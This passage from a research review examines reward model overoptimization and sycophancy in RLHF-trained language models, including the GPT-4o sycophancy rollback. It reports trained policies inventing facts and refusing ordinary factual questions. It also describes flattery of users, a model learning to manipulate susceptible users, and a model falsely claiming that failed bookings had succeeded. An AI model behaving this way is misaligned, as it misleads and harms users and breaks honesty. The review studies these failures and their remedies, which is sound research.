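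Suppose the chance of an error greater than t is 1/t³. A policy that gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a thousand prompts, and otherwise behaves normally, raises its average reward by about 1.5 and its KL divergence by only 0.013 nats. If the chance of such an error were e^(−t), the same behavior would raise the average reward by 1 and the KL divergence by about 1 nat. In the heavy-tailed case, a KL penalty does little to prevent this behavior, and quality barely changes because nearly all the policy's answers stay the same.

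Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and errors are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. In the two open reward models they examined, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. The search could not cover every possible text, but these results make heavy tails an unlikely cause of overoptimization in the two models.

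Kwa and colleagues think errors and quality are more likely to be related. They point out that an error can average zero at every level of quality and still do harm. In an invented example, 10% of answers are good, with a true value of 1, and always score 1. The other 90% are bad, with a true value of 0. Of these, 98% score 0, 1% score 2 and 1% score −2. The scores are right on average for both good and bad answers. The table shows the ideal policy at several levels of optimization pressure.

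| Optimization pressure η | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.0005 |

At first the policy shifts from ordinary bad answers to good ones. As optimization pressure increases, it then shifts to the few bad answers with inflated scores. The bad answers that score −2 don't offset this, because the policy avoids them.

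### Newer models and methods without a reward model

Gold reward doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies from the same two families, using a KL penalty. The gold reward came from two larger reward models combined. Depending on the pairing of policy and proxy, 41% to 66% of the rise in proxy reward had no matching rise in gold reward. Gold reward leveled off and ended at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. In one run, the unmatched share grew from 7% early in training to 39% at the end. The bell-curve noise described above would have kept that share constant, so such noise cannot be the whole explanation.

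The gold reward can stay steady while a policy's behavior changes seriously. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about roughly 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist. Before reinforcement learning, the two starting models invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. Policies trained against the Qwen-based proxy invented them in 97% to 100%. Training against the Llama-based proxy lowered the rate to 17% and 30%, but those policies left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The starting models left 10% and 21% unanswered.

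Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen-based proxy rewarded confident detail, and the Llama-based proxy rewarded displays of diligence. Sycophancy, which optimization can also amplify, hardly changed in this experiment.

Developers who train directly on comparison labels face the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most runs did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then got worse.

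Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost at once. The largest overoptimized less, especially with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the winning and losing answers. Among models of the same size, those that predicted the labels more accurately did not write noticeably better summaries.

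Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to an underconstrained training problem. The loss for each label depends only on the probabilities of the two answers being compared, so many policies can fit the labels while differing on answers that nobody compared.

### How far more labels can go

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest attainable gain in quality grows roughly as

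√min(log M, K)

Two limits produce this formula, and the smaller one applies. Both assume that answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The first is that moving the policy by K nats can raise average quality by at most σ·√(2K). The second comes from the labels, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The best of N random draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ·√(2·log N) above the mean, so even someone who knew the true quality of every compared answer could gain only about σ·√(2·log 2M). Aouad and colleagues prove that well-chosen comparisons can support a gain within a constant factor of the smaller limit, even when the labels are noisy.

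To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold reward from best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the table shows how much of the variation in the peaks each formula explained.

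| Peak gain grows with | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, √log M still fitted well, though log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

If the number of labels is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to about the fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain, and a million would raise it by only 41%. These figures extrapolate from the formula alone, whereas the fitted curves also include an added constant. If the gain grew in proportion to log M instead, a million comparisons would be enough to double it.

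Extra labels cost money but bring rapidly diminishing returns under either formula. The formula also suggests that a tenfold increase in labels justifies optimizing only about 2.3 nats further in KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their results with human preferences or with policies that they train.

### What the remedies achieve

A developer can stop training before quality falls, but needs an independent measure of quality to know when, because the proxy reward keeps rising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes early-stopping indicators, but also points out that reducing optimization pressure doesn't repair an unreliable reward. A KL penalty can also prevent overoptimization, but in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that a penalty strong enough to do so by itself (η =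 5) substantially reduced the final gold reward.

Coste and colleagues combined five reward models trained on the same labels, but with different random starting values for the output layer and the data in a different order. When their scores are averaged, one large error can still change which answer ranks higher. Suppose the five models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Taking the lowest score favors the second answer, 1.5 against 1, as does subtracting half the variance from the average, 1.5 against 0.

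These pessimistic rules worked well when measured with a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. With best-of-n, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization for up to 12,500 answers per prompt, even after reversing 25% of the labels. Averaging alone still led to overoptimization on the noisy labels. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a weak KL penalty (η = 100) prevented it without a notable loss of quality.

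Wang and colleagues got a worse result when they used the lower of two scores from proxies in different model families. Judge models preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting model's 61% of the time, compared with 67% for ordinary training. The experiments differ in several ways, including the number of reward models. Gold reward had also barely fallen under ordinary training, so there was less harm to prevent. Neither proxy could verify facts, and pessimism only helps with errors on which the reward models disagree.

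They had more success using the gold reward in training. They checked a random sample of the policy's answers, replaced the proxy score with the gold score, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy score was much too high. Checking 20% of answers raised the win rate to 71%. Checking only 2%, with penalties ten times as large, gave a win rate of 67%. In real RLHF, careful human judgments would have to replace the gold scores. A training run of this size produces about 307,000 answers, so checking 20% would require more than 61,000 judgments.

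Developers can also collect fresh labels on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same total distance in k rounds instead of one should add b·d·log k to the gold reward, provided that a and b stay the same. Going from two rounds to four would then add as much as going from one to two.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this approach over four rounds, again with a reward model supplying the labels. Overoptimization tended to shrink with each round, but improvement slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four in every variant. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was also safer, because policies that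 continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from that round's overoptimization.

Fresh labels might also do better than the √log M limit suggests. Aouad and colleagues assume that developers choose the pairs without knowing the answers' quality, but a policy that has already improved supplies better answers to compare.

### When the gold standard is a model

These results count against RLHF on outer alignment. The policies did what the proxy rewarded, and quality fell or stopped improving because the proxy was wrong. The damage is greatest under strong optimization, which is the case Hubinger's test covers. Under moderate optimization, the same reward models improved quality, and fresh labels extended the gains. Developers can therefore get good results from RLHF, but only by limiting how strongly they optimize the policy for its objective.

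The gold reward also has errors, so it is harder to say how much quality people would actually lose. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer that one proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The one it scored highest out of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score therefore rose even though the answer got worse.

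Experiments can understate overoptimization when the proxy and the gold model overrate the same answers. Such shared errors are likely in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where both models came from the GPT-3 family. Experiments can also overstate overoptimization, since a gold model may underrate unusual answers that people would like. Wang and colleagues checked their gold reward against two judge models from an unrelated family, which agreed with it on 85% and 86% of pairs. Those judges are also language models, so they may share some of its errors.

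A gold model also leaves out the raters and the errors they miss. Gao and colleagues recognize that the gap between what people label as better and what they really want is another source of overoptimization. They warn that their formulas may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the policies in their experiments were too weak to do.

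## How sycophancy passes from labels to the model

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when accuracy or sound judgment weighs against it. If raters favor agreeable answers, a reward model can predict their choices perfectly and still reward sycophancy. Researchers have looked for the source of sycophancy in the labels, the reward model and the policy.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, but when the user asked whether it was sure, it apologized and switched to India. Claude 1.3, when challenged, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five assistants with both human feedback and other methods, so we can't tell from the behavior alone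 whether human feedback caused it.

### What the labels reward

To find out what raters favor, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer raters preferred from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

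Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a response by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers, other things being equal.

Because agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded both the validity of the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. Their grader, a language model, matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items. One of their three datasets, Community Alignment, has labels from people in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the alternative did, and how often it agreed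 less. The gap is the difference between these two rates, in percentage points.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
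| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the earlier result, raters favored agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters like to see users flattered. They add that a reward model may still learn to reward agreement broadly from raters who had good reason to prefer it.

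The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is harder to excuse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistaken claim in it. Arena voters write their own prompts, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so comparing them does not test the conjecture.

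### Truthful answers against persuasive falsehoods

Existing datasets contain few carefully written falsehoods, so Sharma and colleagues made some. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each sycophantic answer was the one a reward model scored highest among 4,096 drafts, so it was more persuasive than a typical answer.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored sycophantic answers above bare corrections 95% of the time. The bare corrections gave no explanation, which may account for much of this result. When the truthful answer also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher. On the hardest misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the reward model still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

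Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Five people judged each pair without access to the internet. They were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so their mistakes cannot be explained by a wish to have their own words confirmed. Some may have shared the belief, and others may have been unable to tell which answer was right. Much of raters' apparent preference for flattery may therefore come from difficulty judging claims they cannot check.

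Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to what users liked. Human raters supplied the reward model's helpfulness labels, but a language model supplied its harmlessness labels.

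In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues also had the reward model choose among 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its choices were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Its choices improved somewhat when they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it read. The reward model could therefore recognize some falsehoods that it did not ordinarily penalize enough.

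### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when policy optimization makes these preferences worse. Take a prompt that conveys a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with it. Write M_agree for the average of exp(η·r) over those answers and M_correct for the average over the rest. Under the ideal policy π*, the share of agreeing answers is proportional to p · M_agree and the share of the others to (1 − p) · M_correct, so

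odds of agreeing under π* = p / (1 − p) · M_agree / M_correct

Sycophancy on the prompt rises exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. The general theorem expresses the change in agreement as a covariance under the reference policy:

change in agreement = Cov( agreement, exp(η·r) ) / Z(x)

In an illustrative case, the reference policy agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction. In the last column, every correction scores 0.5 higher instead.

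| Optimization pressure η | Agreement when agreeing scores 0.5 higher | Agreement when correcting scores 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 5 | 84% | 3% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.3% |

The same training method can thus increase sycophancy or nearly eliminate it, depending on the sign of the gap. The result also depends on the starting rate. With the same gap in favor of agreement, η = 2 would raise the reference policy's rate of agreement from 1% to only 2.7%.

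Under weak optimization, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which group has the higher average score. Under strong optimization, a few very high scores can outweigh a lower average. Suppose, again for illustration, that all corrections score 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and 5% score 3, for an average of 0.15. Starting from 30%, the share of agreeing answers falls to 24% at η = 1 but rises to 55% at η = 2 and 90% at η = 3. A developer who tested only weak optimization would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy.

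Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. It multiplies an answer's probability by n · U^(n−1), where U is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. As n grows, nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring answers, so agreement with the user increases if it is more common among those answers than among the reference policy's answers overall.

### How the labels create the gap

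Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can directly show which kind raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by averaging over such pairs:

B = average of log( P / (1 − P) ), where P is the chance that the agreeing answer wins

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and labels are unlimited, B equals the difference between the two groups' average scores. A positive B therefore means weak optimization will increase sycophancy.

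B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is −0.09, because the heavy losses count for more in log-odds than the narrow wins. Weak optimization would slightly reduce agreement in this case.

When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters imperfectly, B can have the wrong sign, but only if it is small relative to the reward model's errors. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by two percentage points on average, then any B above 0.22 guarantees that agreeing answers score higher on average. A B of 0.22 corresponds to agreeing answers winning about 56% of the time in every pair.

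Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If the same odds applied to every comparison between agreeing with a false claim and correcting it, then by these formulas η = 2 would raise agreement from 30% to 47%. This assumption is crude because most of the pairs behind the 59% figure do not set a falsehood against a correction, but the calculation shows that a weak preference in the labels can have a large effect on the policy.

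### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 correcting the mistake.

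Corrective answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but supporting answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of them. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as how much they agreed with the user. One told the model to support the user's position and never acknowledge that the position could be wrong, which may have made the answers warmer or more assertive. The researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to that style. They also note that commercial developers often use much larger reward models, and the share could differ for those.

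They next tested whether the sign of the gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They split the prompts by sign and applied best-of-n to answers from a different model, which had not been told to agree or correct. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where supporting answers had scored higher and fell on the others. Some match was to be expected, because they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the answers, but the test does show that a gap measured on artificial answers carries over to another model's ordinary ones. That model was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after PPO training than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

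### A penalty on agreement

A developer who can identify sycophantic answers can subtract a penalty λ from their scores. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that keeps agreement with a false belief from rising above its starting rate:

λ = max( 0, (1/η) · log( M_agree / M_correct ) )

In the first illustrative case, λ is 0.5, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 30%. In the case with rare high scores, no penalty is needed at η = 1, but λ has to be 0.53 at η = 2 and 1.0 at η = 3. The penalized policy has the smallest KL divergence from the unpenalized RLHF policy of all the policies that meet the limit on agreement. The penalty leaves the relative probabilities within each group of answers unchanged, so a well-explained answer keeps its advantage over a confused one that takes the same side.

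Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. Papadatos and Freedman had already shown in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. No one has yet tested whether the minimal penalty keeps more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

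The method depends on a reliable detector of agreement, which could be another language model used as a judge, a small classifier, or a linear probe on a model's internal activations. Users often only imply their position, and it can be hard to tell a neutral answer from a mild endorsement. The policy may also learn to endorse users in ways the detector misses, much as it exploits errors in a reward model.

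The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, because penalizing all agreement would teach a model to contradict people who are right. A developer therefore has to recognize agreement and also know which beliefs are false, which raters often cannot judge. The minimal penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so it leaves in place whatever sycophancy the reference policy already had.

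### The dispute over where sycophancy begins

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy exists before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that, between them, trace it to nearly every stage of training. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM models before any fine-tuning, and more of it after instruction tuning. Also in 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

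Newer studies also disagree. Genadi and colleagues found that small base models abandoned about half of their answers when challenged, while Gupta and colleagues concluded that base models barely give way. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found an internal direction associated with sycophancy very early in the pretraining of OLMo 3, an open model. Blank and colleagues found that the tendency to give way when challenged grew mainly during preference training.

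Yao and colleagues suspected that these studies were measuring different things. They tested 13 versions of open models from five lineages, ranging from base models to released ones. Most had 7 or 8 billion parameters. For two of the lineages, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, they could also test the versions after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. They used multiple-choice questions because they could read a model's probability for each answer letter directly, without a second model to grade its answers.

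### Why flip rates mislead

Most studies report a flip rate, the share of answers that change after a user suggests another. Yao and colleagues split this into two quantities. The lead is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The push is how much of that lead the suggestion takes away. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a base model has a lead of 1, a suggestion with a push of 2 can flip its answer. Suppose that after further training the lead is 5 and the same suggestion has a push of 3. The model now keeps its answer and looks less sycophantic, even though the suggestion moved it further.

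Training after the base stage did increase leads, by a factor of about two to twenty, but it changed accuracy much less. A larger lead makes a model less likely to abandon a right answer when a user suggests a wrong one, but also less likely to accept a correction when its answer is wrong. To separate the two effects, Yao and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by lead and compared models at similar leads.

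Every base model already gave way to some extent to a suggestion placed before the question. A professor's claim influenced the models more than a claim from a stranger described as nearly always wrong, and an insistent user influenced them more than a professor did. In ten such comparisons across four datasets, base and released models had the same order in 196 of 200 cases. Further training widened the differences in three of the five lineages.

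Some of this deference may just be priming. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse B, but it shifted answers toward B at least half as much as a professor's claim that B was right. In the base models, the professor's claim or the user's own opinion raised the log-odds of B by only about one unit more than a bare mention did.

The results were different when the model answered first and the user then objected without giving a reason or an alternative. The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, abandoning 20% or less in almost every group. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and 6% to 52% of their firmest. When the user suggested another answer after the model had answered, the fine-tuned models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came before the question.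 OLMo 2 dropped even its firmest answers every time. The released Qwen2.5 was an exception and usually kept its firmest answers.

Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving way to an objection comes from later training. This explains why Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in base models and why researchers who used conversations found more of it after fine-tuning. It does not explain why Perez and colleagues and nostalgebraist got conflicting results from the same kind of test, or why Genadi and colleagues saw base models give way to bare challenges. Base models are not trained for conversation, and part of the conflict may come from differences in how researchers prompted and graded them. Yao and colleagues tested only two-turn exchanges in which the model answered with a single letter and did not reason first.

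### Separating preference training from the other stages

Later training includes more than preference labels. In Tülu 3, models gave in to objections that came without an argument most often after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning generally caused the largest increase, while preference training added little or nothing. On a test of whether models abandon correct answers, OLMo 3's sycophancy rose by 8.0 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning, 2.2 points with DPO and 11.7 points with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Base models also scored high on this test, which again conflicts with the claim that they rarely give in.

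If sycophancy increases during training on checkable answers, raters' approval in that stage cannot be the cause, because a program supplies the reward. AI feedback can also add sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge, and grading instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed those values. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

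The stage at which a behavior appears also doesn't always show what caused it. If developers fine-tune a new model on answers from an assistant already trained with RLHF, the new model can pick up habits that raters rewarded in the old one. In a stage-by-stage comparison, those habits would appear to come from supervised fine-tuning. The open models used DPO for the preference stage, so its effects may differ from those of optimizing a policy against a reward model.

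### How much of it counts against RLHF

A reward that favors agreement with a false claim fails Hubinger's test of outer alignment, no matter how sycophantic the model was before training, and stronger optimization makes the failure worse. But the public reward models favored correction on most prompts, and on those prompts RLHF reduces sycophancy. The evidence therefore supports the criticism that the reward is wrong for a sizable minority of false beliefs, more often for those that raters cannot easily check, but not the broader claim that human approval teaches flattery.

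RLHF's share of the sycophancy in a finished assistant is less certain. Evidence from the open models suggests that much of it comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, although OpenAI has partly blamed the sycophancy of a 2025 GPT-4o update on giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. RLHF is also partly responsible for the sycophancy it fails to remove. Sharma and colleagues point out that training with a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it from Claude 2, but Claude 2 remained sycophantic. Even a correct reward may leave some sycophancy in place. In the illustrative case, the ideal policy still agreed with the false claim 14% of the time at η = 2.

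If a policy agrees with users because the reward favors agreement, the failure is one of outer alignment. It is harder to classify models that abandon their most confident answers when a user objects without giving a reason. The reward may favor giving way in such conversations, or the models may have learned a general habit of complying from examples in which the user was usually right. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to use the reward model from training to score a reply that gives way and one that stands firm, then check whether the policy gives way even when standing firm scores higher.

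## Sycophancy in deployed assistants

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, just after the rollback and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

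### What the GPT-4o update changed

OpenAI trains such updates by supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. These signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes to how user feedback was used, to memory and to how recent the data was. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

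A simple formula shows how adding a reward can tip the balance. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of a main reward and a thumbs reward:

r = (1 − w) · r_main + w · r_thumbs

Here w is the weight on the thumbs reward. In an illustrative case, a sycophantic answer scores 1 lower than a frank one on the main reward and 2 higher on the thumbs reward, so the gap in total reward is 3w − 1. The table assumes that the reference policy gives sycophantic answers 10% of the time and that η is 5.

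| Weight on thumbs reward | Gap in favor of sycophancy | Sycophantic answers under the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 6.3% |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 58% |

Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 still leaves the policy less sycophantic than it was before reinforcement learning, but raising it to 0.4 makes it more than twice as sycophantic. Changes that each look harmless when tested separately could add up to a failure in the same way.

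### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations in areas such as math, coding and personality. The company's safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harms by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing the results, and people seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

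The A/B test was a poor check on this particular change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the signal OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to earn users' approval should score well on those ratings even if it earns that approval through sycophancy.

The rollout ended on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. To limit the damage, it edited the system prompt that night, which is the set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

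OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, personality and other behavior as reasons to block a release. It said it would act on testers' impressions of these problems even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

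### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI knows what it changed, which tests it ran and why it went ahead, but it is less sure why the model became sycophantic. In its first account, it stated outright that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had drifted toward supportive but insincere answers as a result. In its second, it called its explanation an early assessment. It believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

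Neither account reports a training run that left out only the thumbs reward, which would have tested the explanation directly. If the explanation is correct, the episode is stronger evidence against using user approval as a reward than against RLHF with hired raters. It doesn't show that hired raters avoid the problem, because OpenAI did not disclose how much of the main signal came from their labels.

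### When the judge is the person being flattered

Feedback from users may reward sycophancy more than feedback from hired raters does. A user who clicks thumbs-up may have made the claim or decision that the answer praises. Hired raters also miss errors, but they usually judge answers to someone else's question, so they gain nothing when the answer agrees with the person who asked. Users also follow no rating guidelines, and they often respond before they have seen how the advice turns out.

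Developers still have good reasons to want user feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) notes that this feedback is free to collect, could allow continuous training and could help a model adapt to each person. Using it also fits a company's commercial interest in satisfied users.

A model normally has no information about the hired rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But users reveal things about themselves in conversation, so a model can learn to treat different users differently. This distinction is weaker when hired raters hold the conversations themselves, as they did for HH-RLHF.

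### A simulation with a few susceptible users

To test whether training would exploit this information, Williams and colleagues used language models to play the users and give feedback. They trained a safety-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters in four settings, including personal support, travel booking and political questions. Because thumbs ratings apply to single answers, the researchers used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only answers marked good or bad, not comparisons between answers. In each round, the model trained on feedback about its own latest conversations.

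At first, every simulated user gave feedback that could reward harmful behavior, and the model learned such behavior within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users susceptible in the personal-support setting. The model learned to recognize and manipulate those users while still behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. Targeting users this way earns the most reward when a few approve of bad answers and the rest do not.

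Average scores can hide misbehavior that affects only a few users. If 2% of users were susceptible and a model misbehaved with all of them and nobody else, 98% of its conversations would look normal. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

Mixing safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another language model filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

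The researchers simulated the users and built the flawed feedback into the simulation. They also described the susceptible users to the model as gullible or dependent, although the result held without that description. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when such users exist and the model can identify them, but not how common they are. Training also produced harmful behavior in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to one small model.

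### What sycophantic answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines how often assistants endorse users' actions and how this affects people. The study tested 11 models from seven developers on three sets of prompts. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On prompts describing harmful actions, such as deception, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

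The study's headline result is that AI models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The 49 matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase.

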